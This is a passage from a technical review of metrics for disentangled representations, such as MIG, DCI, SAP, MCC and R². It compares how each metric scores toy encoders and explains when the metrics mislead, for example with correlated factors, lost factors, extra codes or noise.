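where *P*(*i*,*j*) is the share of pictures with the factor in bin *i* and the code in bin *j*. If the two are unrelated, *P*(*i*,*j*) equals *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) and the result is 0. The most a code can reveal is the factor's entropy *H*(*v*), which is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for a factor recorded in ten equally full bins.

The mutual information gap (MIG) comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), which presents it as a metric that needs no classifier. For each factor, MIG finds the two codes that reveal the most about it, subtracts the second value from the first and divides by the factor's entropy:

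MIG(*v*) = [*I*(*v*, best code) − *I*(*v*, second-best code)] / *H*(*v*)

The final score is the average gap over all factors. For encoder A, the gap is (3.32 − 0)/3.32 = 1 for both factors, so the score is 1. For B, the mutual information between a code and a factor is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Since ρ² is ½, each code carries about half a bit of information about size, so the gap and the score are both 0. The two codes together determine size exactly, but MIG measures each code separately. If we count C's missing second code as uninformative, its gap is 1 for size and 0 for brightness, so its score is 0.5.

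MIG measures compactness but doesn't measure whether a factor's best code also holds other factors. Suppose size and brightness are integers from 0 to 9, and an encoder writes both into one two-digit code, so that 47 means size 4 and brightness 7. Its other code is always 0. MIG is then 1 for both factors, although the encoder has not separated them.

Do and Tran proposed JEMMIG to address this. It is the joint entropy of the factor and its best code, minus the gap between the two highest values of mutual information. Lower scores are better. A code that holds only size scores 3.32 − 3.32 = 0. The two-digit code scores 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, which is the amount of information it also holds about brightness. Another variant, MIG-sup, computes the gap in mutual information between the two factors that each code holds the most information about. The two-digit code holds equal information about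 both factors, so its gap is 0.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score also looks at each code in turn. It compares the information a code carries about its leading factor with the information it carries about the others:

modularity(*z*) = 1 − Σ *I*(other factor, *z*)² / [(*K* − 1) × *I*(leading factor, *z*)²]

Here *K* is the number of factors, and an encoder's score is the average over its codes. A scores 1. B scores 0 because its two values are equal, which makes the fraction 1. Like A, C scores 1, even though brightness is missing from its codes. Only the separate explicitness score, which comes from a simple classifier trained on all the codes, would show that.

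Modularity squares the information a code carries about factors other than its main one, so a small amount lowers the score only slightly. In the milder mix, the first code carries 1 bit about size and 0.21 bits about brightness, so its modularity is 1 − 0.21², or about 0.96.

Compactness and modularity scores can differ sharply for the same encoder. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a representation of four angles that stored each angle as a sine and a cosine. The modularity score was 1.0 because each code carried information about only one angle. MIG, which measures compactness, was 0.0 because the sine and cosine were equally informative, leaving no gap between them. Likewise, a MIG of 0 would not indicate a problem for a block of codes that describes a species.

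InfoMEC, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023, reports modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. For modularity, it divides a code's information about its leading factor by the sum of its information about each factor, then rescales this ratio so that an even split gives 0. A and C score 1 and B scores 0. The milder mix scores 0.66, much lower than on Ridgeway and Mozer's metric, because InfoMEC does not square the values.

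The Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI), from Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, fills each cell with the information one code has about a factor, divided by the information all the codes together have about it. For a row or column of cells, it then computes

exclusivity = largest value − root mean square of the other values

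Applying this to a row gives the modularity of a code, and applying it to a column gives the compactness of a factor. Explicitness is the information all the codes contain about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy.

On EDI, A scores 1 for both modularity and compactness, and B scores 0 for both because its equal values cancel. To calculate modularity, EDI adds up the scores of the codes that belong to each factor, caps each sum at 1 and averages over the factors. C scores only 0.5 because no code belongs to brightness. Its modularity is 1 on Ridgeway and Mozer's metric, so readers need to know which formula a paper used.

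Julka and colleagues estimate mutual information with a small neural network instead of bins. They present this as an advantage over metrics whose results depend on an arbitrary choice of readout. Their method avoids choosing a number of bins, but the network must be trained and has its own settings.

### Looking inside a trained readout

The simplest metric based on prediction is the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score. It fits a linear regression to predict each factor from each code separately, and records the share of the factor's variance that the code explains. As with MIG, the score is the gap between the two highest shares for each factor, averaged over factors. For size, A's codes explain 100% and 0%, a gap of 1, while B's explain 50% each, a gap of 0. C scores 0.5 on average, again because it has lost brightness. The milder mix also scores 0.5, because its codes explain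 75% and 25%.

For categorical factors, SAP uses classification accuracy instead, so a code with no information about the factor can still score above zero by guessing. If the ecologists record each animal only as large or small, A's first code predicts the category perfectly and its second is right 50% of the time by chance. The gap is 0.5, so a perfect encoder gets half the maximum score unless the accuracy is rescaled.

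To compute DCI, Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one readout to predict each factor from all the codes, then measure how much it relies on each code. They record the results in a matrix *R*, where *R*ᵢⱼ is the importance of code *i* for predicting factor *j*. If the readout is a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, the importance is the absolute value of the code's weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance is the share of splits that use the code.

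To score a code's disentanglement, DCI converts its row into proportions, *P*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *R*ᵢₖ, and measures how concentrated they are:

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ

The logarithm has base *K*, the number of factors. A code that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score weights each code by its share of the total importance, so codes that no readout uses hardly affect it. Completeness, which is DCI's name for compactness, applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of codes as the base. Informativeness is the readout's prediction error.

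With encoder B, the exact linear readouts are *s* = 0.71*z*₁ + 0.71*z*₂ and *e* = 0.71*z*₁ − 0.71*z*₂. All four importances are 0.71, so the proportions in each row are ½ and ½, and *D*ᵢ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. Completeness is 0 by the same arithmetic. The prediction error is also 0, which is the best possible score. These scores correctly reflect that B contains all the information about *s* and *e* but separates none of it. Encoder A has disentanglement and completeness of 1, and its prediction error is also 0.

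C has a disentanglement score of 1. Its completeness for brightness is undefined because no code is important for predicting brightness, but the prediction error for brightness is as large as if the readout always guessed the average. Readers can therefore detect C's defect from DCI only if the paper reports the error for each factor.

DCI scores between 0 and 1 depend on the number of factors as well as on how a code's importance is split. A code whose importance is split 90% to 10% between two factors scores 0.53. If the data set has five factors and the code ignores the other three, the same split scores 0.80, because the base of the logarithm is larger. DCI also penalizes partial mixing heavily. In the milder mix, the weights of 0.87 and 0.5 give proportions of 63% and 37%, and a score of 0.05.

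DCI measures how widely a factor is spread across codes better than MIG does. In one test, Carbonneau and colleagues represented angles with eight codes, two for each angle. If both codes for an angle matter equally, completeness is 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67, and the value estimated with random forests was about 0.7. When the researchers stored each of two factors in four identical codes, completeness fell to about 0.4, while MIG was 0 in both cases.

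### How the choice of readout changes DCI

Eastwood and Williams compared four models on computer-generated pictures of a teapot whose colour and viewing angle varied. The table shows results for three of them. The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty, and InfoGAN is an image generator trained so that some of its inputs can be recovered from its pictures.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest | Error, lasso | Error, random forest |
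|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has by far the lowest error of the three with the lasso, but the highest with random forests. The autoencoders apparently held more information about the factors, but in a form that a linear readout could not use. InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE in disentanglement also shrinks, from 0.09 with the lasso to 0.01 with random forests.

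DCI-ES, by Eastwood and colleagues, measures this dependence. It trains readouts of increasing capacity and plots their prediction error against capacity. The added explicitness score comes from the area under this curve, so it is high when even a small readout has a low error. For the teapot pictures, InfoGAN would probably have a lower error than the autoencoders with small readouts and a higher error with large ones.

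DCI-ES also adds a size score, which compares the number of codes with the number of factors. A and B get the same size score because both have two codes for two factors. They also get the same explicitness score because the smallest linear readout recovers both factors from either encoder. Only their disentanglement and completeness scores differ. Explicitness is more useful for a representation like the raw image, which contains all the information about the factors but needs a large readout to recover them.

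### Matching codes with factors

Joshi and colleagues reviewed papers on identifiability and found that the most common metrics were the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), *R*² and DCI's disentanglement score. Researchers still use the first two; for example, *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports both.

MCC takes the absolute correlation between every factor and every code. It then assigns a different code to each factor in the way that makes the total correlation as large as possible, and averages the correlations of the matched pairs:

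MCC = (1/*K*) max_π Σₖ |corr(*v*ₖ, *z*_π(k))|

where π is the assignment of codes to factors. The one-to-one rule prevents a single code from counting twice. Suppose an encoder outputs (*s*+*e*)/√2 and pure noise. The first code has a correlation of 0.71 with both factors, so if each factor could simply take its best code, the encoder would score 0.71. With the rule, one factor has to take the noise, and the score drops to 0.35.

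Encoder A has an MCC of 1. In B, every code has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with every factor, so both possible assignments give an MCC of 0.71. B mixes the two factors as evenly as possible, so this is the lowest MCC that any rotation of A can have. An even mix of four factors would score 0.5, so an MCC is hard to interpret without knowing the number of factors.

C's only code matches size perfectly. Joshi and colleagues average over the matched pairs only, which gives C a score of 1. Counting the unmatched factor as zero would give 0.5. If there are more codes than factors, *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for methods that learn causal factors, keeps the best-matching codes and ignores the rest.

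MCC usually uses Pearson's correlation, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line. An encoder that outputs (*s*³, *e*³) separates the factors perfectly but has an MCC of 0.77. With Spearman's rank correlation, its MCC is 1, because cubing numbers doesn't change their order. Pearson's version therefore suits claims to recover factors up to order and scale, while Spearman's suits claims that also allow each factor to be stretched unevenly along its own axis.

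### When *R*² is the right score for B

In this literature, *R*² usually comes from a linear readout that predicts a factor from all the codes. A and B both score 1 for each factor. C scores 1 for size and 0 for brightness, for an average of 0.5.

*R*² cannot be used to tell A from B because the readout can undo any invertible linear mix of the codes, just as it does when it predicts the label. The best possible *R*² is therefore the same for every such mix.

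If a theorem shows only that the factors can be recovered up to a linear mix, it gives no reason to expect a high MCC, and a low MCC would not contradict it. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) therefore uses MCC to test the recovery of individual factors and *R*² to test the recovery of a subspace, where the choice of axes doesn't matter.

The axes of the factors themselves may also be arbitrary. An animal's position in a picture has two dimensions, usually recorded as horizontal and vertical. An encoder that measures position along the two diagonals is just as valid, but MIG and DCI would give it 0. Eastwood and Williams discuss a statistical version of this problem. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, the factors can be recovered only up to a rotation. They write that informativeness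 is still valid in that case, but disentanglement and completeness are not, because those two scores depend on which rotation the model happened to learn.

Carbonneau and colleagues go further, arguing that a rotated copy of a perfect representation still keeps the factors independent and that a metric should be able to correct for the rotation. Such a metric would give B a perfect score. Eastwood and Williams considered using the true factors to find the best rotation, but decided against it because the models they want to evaluate will not have access to those factors when in use.

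That objection seems too strong where some labels exist. An ecologist could find the rotation from a few hundred labelled pictures and apply it to every later picture without more labels. But that makes a new encoder, B plus a rotation, and the ecologist should report the score for that. An *R*² of 1 would mislead someone who takes B as it is and deletes one code to get rid of brightness, because they would lose half the variance of size and keep half the variance of brightness.

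Papers that divide the codes into blocks often report *R*² for each block, which makes sense because the axes within a block are arbitrary. *CausalVerse* predicts each true block from the corresponding learned block, while *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* predicts it from the whole learned representation. The second method shows only that the codes contain the information, not which block contains it. Neither method shows that a block is free of other information.

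### The scores side by side

The table gives the scores of the three encoders and the milder mix, whose codes are 0.87*s* + 0.5*e* and 0.5*s* − 0.87*e*. The MIG and EDI scores are calculated assuming that each factor is recorded in ten equally full bins.

| Metric | Property it is meant to measure | Labels needed | A | Milder mix | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | Modularity | Pairs of pictures that share a factor | 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) | 100% |
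| FactorVAE score | Modularity | Groups of pictures that share a factor | 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) | 50% (chance) |
| MIG | Compactness | Factor values | 1 | About 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Modularity score | Modularity | Factor values | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoMEC, modularity | Modularity | Factor values | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 1 |
| EDI, modularity | Modularity | Factor values | 1 | About 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAP | Compactness | Factor values | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
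| DCI, disentanglement | Modularity | Factor values | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI, completeness | Compactness | Factor values | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | Undefined for *e* |
| MCC | One code per factor, up to order and scale | Factor values | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1 (matched pairs only) |
| *R*², linear readout | Recovery up to a linear mix | Factor values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Almost every metric distinguishes A from B, but their scores for the milder mix vary widely. Metrics meant to measure modularity give it anything from 0.05 to a perfect score. A score of 0.9 therefore has no general meaning, and scores from two papers can be compared only if both use the same metric with the same settings.

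The metrics also disagree on real models. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on two image data sets and ranked them with each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were nearly reversed, even between metrics designed for the same property. The best of the 36 models therefore often depends on the metric, and an author who computes several metrics can choose the one that favours their method. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with random forests as the best all-round choice, although it was the slowest metric they tested and its readouts need careful tuning.

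### Scores that need no labels

Few image datasets label every factor, so researchers have also looked for scores that need only the images and the encoder. The mutual information between pairs of codes should be low if the codes represent separate things, but Do and Tran point out that two codes of pure noise would score best on this measure. Their own scores therefore also reward information about the image.

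One of these scores, WSEPIN, measures how much information each code gives about the picture that the other codes do not. For a code *zᵢ*, this is *I*(*x*, *zᵢ* | *z*₋ᵢ), where *x* is the picture and *z*₋ᵢ is all the codes except *zᵢ*. WSEPIN averages this over the codes, giving more weight to the informative ones. A code that is pure noise or a copy of another code adds nothing to the score.

Like any label-free score for a single encoder, WSEPIN cannot distinguish A from B. Suppose each code has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which keeps the information finite. Each code of A and B then provides 3.33 bits about the picture that the encoder's other code does not. C's only code also provides 3.33 bits, so all three encoders get the same score. WSEPIN can show that codes are informative and don't duplicate one another, but not that they correspond to size and brightness.

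Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares pairs of models trained with the same settings but different random seeds. For each pair, it measures how similar every code of one model is to every code of the other, using rank correlations or lasso weights. The score is high when each informative code in one model resembles exactly one code in the other. It ignores differences in order and sign, as well as codes that carry almost no information. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

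The method assumes that disentangled models resemble one another, while each entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. If some settings reliably lead to A and others lead to a different random rotation each time, the ranking will correctly place the first group higher. The assumption is plausible for variational autoencoders because their training adds independent noise to each code, which can favour certain axes. But runs that all converged on B would also get the highest scores.

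Other kinds of encoder may have no preferred axes, or may prefer the wrong ones, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence for them. Researchers could check the assumption by testing, on a similar data set with known factors, whether the models that agree most also have the highest DCI scores. Kim and Mnih suggested in 2018 that metrics that use labels could serve as a standard for testing metrics that don't. Julka and colleagues wrote in 2024 that label-free metrics had "not progressed well", and that this had limited the evaluation of disentanglement on real data.

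## When explicit metrics give the wrong score

Carbonneau and colleagues found that different metrics often rank the same encoders differently. Locatello and colleagues found more agreement among six metrics across their much larger set of models. All but Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score correlated with one another, strongly on data sets of flat shapes and mildly on the rest. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well, and so did MIG and DCI.

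Agreement between two metrics doesn't prove that either is right. The milder mix, an encoder with codes 0.87*s* + 0.5*e* and 0.5*s* − 0.87*e*, scored 100% on both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics, so the two may agree partly because they share a flaw.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) uses small invented encoders to test whether each metric gives a high score to every representation with the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every representation without it. Two metrics gave high scores to entangled representations. In one test, three codes each copied one of two factors, chosen at random for every picture, and the BetaVAE score was 99.67%. In another, all three codes were weighted sums of all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the FactorVAE score was 100%.

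SAP made the opposite error and scored a disentangled representation too low. Each code was the 15th power of one of two factors, so it depended on that factor only. SAP gave a score of 0.32 because it fits straight lines, which match a 15th power poorly.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues' objection to DCI is more debatable. Suppose there are 11 factors, and each code has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. DCI gives 0.60, which they consider too low for codes that mostly represent one factor each. If the remaining 20% all went to a single factor, the score would rise to 0.79. This increase is odd if the concern is leakage, because a readout can exploit one concentrated leak more easily than ten faint ones.

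Of the five metrics examined, only MIG passed both tests, but it was judged purely as a measure of compactness. It still gives a perfect score to the two-digit code that stores size and brightness together.

### Codes that share a factor between them

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes two ways a mixed representation can score well. One is that most metrics select the best code for each factor separately, so the same code can represent several factors.

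Mahon and colleagues give an example with blue and yellow squares and circles. The first code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the other two combinations, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. The second code is initially noise. If it changes to predict shape with 70% accuracy, they argue that the encoder is closer to having one code for colour and another for shape, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from 0.25 to 0.15.

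Whether this is an error depends on which property is being measured. Both metrics measure compactness, which has fallen because shape is now represented by two codes instead of one. The example is a better argument against using either metric as an overall score for disentanglement than against using it to measure compactness.

The other flaw is harder to excuse. Any metric that compares one code with one factor at a time will miss information that only a combination of codes provides. Suppose two codes are each 0 or 1, and the season is winter exactly when they differ. Neither code alone gives any information about the season, but together they identify it. A content block could therefore contain the season in full and still score as if it contained nothing about it.

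Mahon and colleagues propose two replacements. Single-neuron classification assigns a different code to each factor and measures how accurately that code alone predicts the factor. Neuron knockout trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all the codes, trains another without the assigned code, and records the drop in accuracy. If the drop is small, the remaining codes also encode the factor.

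On the pictures of coloured solids in a room, the network predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy on average when given all of a β-VAE's codes. When given only the code assigned to each factor, it scored 19.9%, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Removing the assigned code lowered the network's score by only 8 points, which is good evidence that the other codes contained most of the information. Knockout would also detect the winter example, because a neural network can combine two codes.

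### Validating a metric with a task

To show that their metrics were better than the old ones, Mahon and colleagues used compositional generalization, the ability to recognise familiar features in a new combination. They trained encoders on pictures that excluded one combination of size and shape, then tested whether a neural readout could identify both features in the excluded pictures. With the β-VAE on the coloured solids, accuracy was about 15%, compared with almost 100% when they held back pictures at random.

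Across six methods and three data sets, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with single-neuron classification and 0.72 with knockout, compared with 0.57 with MIG and 0.46 with DCI's disentanglement score. Mahon and colleagues take the high correlations as support both for their metrics and for using the task to study disentanglement. The first inference assumes that the task measures disentanglement, and the second assumes that the metrics do. The argument is circular, because neither assumption has independent support. Encoder B could handle any new combination with the right readout, so success at the task doesn't require separate codes.

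The data are also limited. Accuracy was barely above guessing on two of the three data sets, so 12 of the 18 points carry little information. The other six points, from the coloured solids, gave correlations of 0.85 for single-neuron classification and 0.80 for MIG. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.12 to 0.98, which is too wide to rank the two metrics.

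### Encoders with a known answer

A better test of a metric is to build the encoder by hand, so that bad training cannot explain a wrong score. Joshi and colleagues did this by sampling factor values, calculating codes from them with a chosen formula and giving both to the metrics. They usually used five factors and 1,000 samples.

They tested metrics for four properties. A metric should give the same encoder the same score whether or not the factors are correlated. It should give a perfect score when the encoder recovers every factor that can vary freely, and a lower score if the encoder misses any of them. Extra codes should not change the score if the encoder still recovers the same factors equally well. Random codes should score about 0.

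| Metric | Unaffected by correlated factors | Detects lost factors correctly | Unaffected by extra codes | About 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| *R*² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI, disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |

MIG does much worse with correlated factors than in Sepliarskaia and colleagues' tests, because their proof assumed that a code for one factor contains almost no information about the others. Correlation between factors violates that assumption. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, a perfectly separated encoder had a MIG score of about 0.8 when the factors were independent and about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99.

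### When size and brightness go together

Suppose an encoder outputs two codes, 0.8*s* + 0.6*e* and 0.6*s* + 0.8*e*, where *s* is size and *e* is brightness. If size and brightness are independent, the first code has a correlation of 0.8 with size, and the second has the same correlation with brightness. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is therefore 0.80.

Now suppose the pictures come from a region where large animals graze in open fields, so size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of the first code with size rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.34. The code's variance rises from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.864. The correlation between the code and size is therefore 1.34/√1.864, or 0.98. By symmetry, the second code has the same correlation with brightness, so the MCC is 0.98.

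The encoder has not changed. If a cloud passes over and *e* falls by 1 while the same animal stands in front of the camera, the first code still falls by 0.6. The score rose only because brightness in this sample is so similar to size that mixing it in makes little difference.

Joshi and colleagues give a general formula. For two codes proportional to *s* + ε*e* and ε*s* + *e*, with ε between 0 and 1 and a correlation of ρ between the factors, it reduces to

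MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

In the example, ε is 0.75. The score approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, and is lowest at ρ = −ε, where it is 0.66. In their experiments, a mixed encoder reached an MCC of 0.97.

They state that MCC rises towards 1 for mixed encoders in general, but they derive this for mixes like this one, and encoder B is an exception. At a factor correlation of 0.9, B's "size plus brightness" code has a correlation of 0.97 with either factor, but its "size minus brightness" code has a correlation of only 0.22, so B's MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Correlated factors can therefore raise or lower the score, and a reader who doesn't know how the encoder mixes the factors can't correct for the effect.

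When factors are correlated, DCI is better at telling mixed encoders from separated ones, but in these experiments it dropped almost to zero for anything beyond slight mixing. This made an encoder that contained every factor in mixed form hard to distinguish from one that contained nothing. *R*² stays at 1 for both A and B at every correlation, so it cannot tell them apart. *R*² is also less stable than the table suggests when a factor is missing. Encoder C outputs only size, but if size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, a linear readout of C's code would explain 81% of the variance in brightness.

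This problem is serious for research on changing environments, because content and environment are often correlated in the data. Camera-trap sites, for example, differ in their animals as well as their vegetation. This correlation encourages a model to mix the two, and can also raise the mixed encoder's MCC. Researchers with enough labelled pictures can avoid this by scoring the encoder on a balanced sample, in which every animal size is equally common at every brightness. If the data contain no large animals in dark scenes, they will have to collect more pictures. The same problem affects measures of leakage, where conditioning on the label helps.

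### A mixed pair behind a good average

Correlated data also affect what an encoder learns. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 2,880 variational autoencoders without labels, most of them on pictures in which two factors were correlated.

They prove that, if the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent codes, the model cannot both match the data perfectly and separate the factors. For example, if size and brightness are correlated, A's codes are correlated too, but B's codes, "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness", are independent when the factors are normal with equal variance. A training objective that favours independent codes will therefore favour B, though it may rescale each code.

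The trained models behaved similarly. In one experiment, 180 models were trained on pictures in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. Even the model with the best DCI score had two codes that each mixed size and angle. One code followed the direction in which the two factors usually changed together, and the other ran across it.

Träuble and colleagues measured this with a score for each pair of factors. They treated the table of importances as a set of links between factors and codes, and removed links weaker than a threshold, which they varied gradually. The score is the threshold at which the two factors become connected through shared codes, so a higher score means more mixing. For size and angle it averaged 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for other pairs. When the training factors were independent, both figures were 0.08. The effect was much smaller on two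 other data sets, where the scores were 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

They found that standard metrics computed over all factors were not enough to reveal the problem, and DCI shows why. An encoder might have four codes that each hold one of six factors perfectly, and two codes that each mix the remaining pair evenly. Each mixed code scores 1 − log₆ 2, or 0.61, so if all six codes have equal weight, the average is 0.87. The encoder can get this high score even if the mixed pair is species and site, the only two factors the researcher needed to separate.

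The importance table would show this immediately, so papers should print it alongside the average. The table also helps fix the problem. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to find the two mixed codes and fit a linear regression from them to the two factors, which reduced the pair's score from 0.38 to 0.17.

### Lost factors

An encoder can also score well even if it leaves factors out. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that copied some of ten independent factors perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor remained, because it averages only over matched pairs. *R*² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost, as it should.

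The paper is inconsistent about DCI. The caption to its overview figure says that DCI's disentanglement score stays perfect when nine of the ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this, but the section on the experiment says that the score declines steadily.

Both can be correct, because the result depends on how the software scales the importances. A lasso gives a lost factor weights close to zero, so the factor drops out of the calculation and the score stays near 1. Common software for tree readouts scales each factor's importances to add up to 1, even for factors that the codes cannot predict. The importances for a lost factor are then noise, spread over all the codes. If they are spread evenly, the score is 0.86 for an encoder that keeps nine of ten factors, 0.35 for one that keeps five, and 0 for one that keeps a single factor. This would explain the decline, since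 the main experiments seem to have used trees. An author who reports DCI should therefore name the readout and its scaling, and give the prediction error for each factor.

An encoder can leave out a factor without losing information. If one factor is the cube of another, for example, it needs to encode only one of them. *R*² and DCI scored this case correctly, because a nonlinear readout could recover the missing factor from the one that remained. They failed when the missing factor depended on two others. In a camera-trap picture, an animal's apparent size depends on its body size and its distance. An encoder with codes for both has all the information about apparent size, but these metrics may still give it a lower score because it has no separate code for apparent size. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. That may be too pessimistic, since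 a flexible enough readout with enough data could learn to divide the code for body size by the code for distance.

### More codes than factors

Most modern encoders have hundreds or thousands of codes, while a data set may record only a handful of factors. The extra codes can lower a good encoder's score. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over its own group of codes, such as a sine and a cosine, and never mixed factors. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors were still fully recoverable. DCI correctly stayed near 1, because each code still related to only one factor.

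Extra codes can also make a bad encoder look better. When every code was a linear mix of all five factors, DCI's score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This is probably because some mixes resemble a single factor by chance. The best match for a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it among five random mixes, and nearly 0.9 among 50. If a readout relies mainly on the best matches, the encoder will seem to separate the factors even though its typical code is as mixed as before.

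*R*² also collapsed when some of the extra codes were nonlinear functions of several factors, although the overview caption describes it as robust to extra codes. A researcher comparing an encoder of 50 codes with one of 500 could therefore mistake a difference in size for a difference in separation. To check, they could also score mixed and separated encoders built at each size.

### What noise scores

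MCC gives a null encoder a score above 0 because unrelated variables are slightly correlated in a finite sample, and the score is computed from the best matches. Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise scores roughly √(2 ln *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of codes and *n* is the number of samples.

They report that noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were twice as many samples as codes and equal numbers of codes and factors. They conclude that the ratio *m*/*n* determines the score, and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio is 0.1 or more.

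Their own formula doesn't support a rule based only on the ratio of codes to samples, because it depends directly on the number of samples but only on the logarithm of the number of codes. For 4,096 codes and 500 samples, the ratio is about 8 and the formula gives 0.18. For 10 codes and 100 samples, the ratio is only 0.1, but the formula gives 0.21.

The figure of 0.83 is doubtful. The paper does not state the sample size behind it. The theoretical values listed next to the observed scores all fit 10 codes, which would mean 20 samples at a codes-to-samples ratio of 0.5. But with 20 samples, the best of 10 noise codes has an average correlation of only about 0.42 with a normally distributed factor, and MCC cannot average more than that. With two codes and four samples, which have the same ratio, MCC would still average at most 0.67. The experiment may have used other settings, or the calculation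 may contain a mistake. Noise certainly inflates MCC in small samples, but 0.83 is not a reliable general estimate of how much.

Researchers can measure the inflation for their own data. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a null encoder with the same number of codes, factors and samples, and reporting the result beside the real score. Researchers can also shuffle the factor values among the pictures, moving each picture's values as a unit. This preserves the correlations among the factors and among the codes but breaks the link between factors and codes. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives a range of scores for an uninformative encoder. If that range centres on 0.18, an MCC of 0.25 is weak evidence that the codes carry information about the factors, while 0.9 is clear evidence that they do, though each code may still mix several factors.

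The other metrics were less affected. *R*² stayed near 0 for noise because it is computed on samples that were not used to fit the readout. DCI rose moderately when there were many codes for the number of samples. For informative encoders, however, MCC needed the least data, usually settling by about 100 samples. DCI needed about 500, and several metrics based on mutual information returned no value with 50. An ecologist with only 60 labelled pictures therefore has few good metrics to choose from.

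### Choosing a metric

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing the number of codes with the number of samples, reporting a null-encoder baseline and checking whether the factors are correlated. They consider MCC, DCI and *R*² reliable if the factors are independent and there is one code per factor. If there are more codes than factors, they recommend using several metrics and comparing the encoder with others that have one code per factor.

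The checklist recommends *R*² for correlated factors. But a perfect *R*² does not show that size and brightness are in separate codes, because B also gets one. An author making that claim would do better to use a balanced sample and report the scores for each pair of factors.

Current practice is far from this. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover the true factors behind data. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on MCC, nine on *R*² and two on DCI. Several reported no standard metric. MCC, the most popular choice, was the one that failed all four tests, although many of those 25 papers may have used it under conditions where it works.

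The encoders in these tests were all formulas, so trained encoders may fail in other ways or avoid some of these failures. Joshi and colleagues also left out discrete factors, such as species and site, and encoders with random output, such as variational autoencoders, which add noise to their codes. Researchers who work with either would need to build and score control encoders of the same kind.

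## Measuring the separation of content from environment

Most of the metrics described so far need labels for every factor, which real data rarely provide. A camera-trap picture usually comes with two labels, the species and the environment, such as a site or season. These labels can help to test whether one block of the representation holds the content and another the environment, which is what most papers on changing environments claim. They aren't enough to identify which code holds an animal's size and which holds its pose.

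### Four probes for two blocks

To test whether a representation separates content from environment, a researcher freezes the encoder and trains four probes. Two predict the content, one from the content block and one from the environment block, and the other two predict the environment from the same blocks. If the representation is well separated, the probes predict content well from the content block and badly from the environment block, and the reverse holds for environment.

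The table shows these scores for encoders A, B and C as *R*², the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains. The first code serves as the content block and the second as the environment block. C has no second code, so its environment block is empty.

| Encoder | Size from content block | Brightness from content block | Size from environment block | Brightness from environment block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
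| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C has the same scores as A in the first three columns, and only the last column shows that C has lost the brightness. Rotating the codes within a block doesn't change any of the four scores, so a block can use as many codes as it takes to represent a species.

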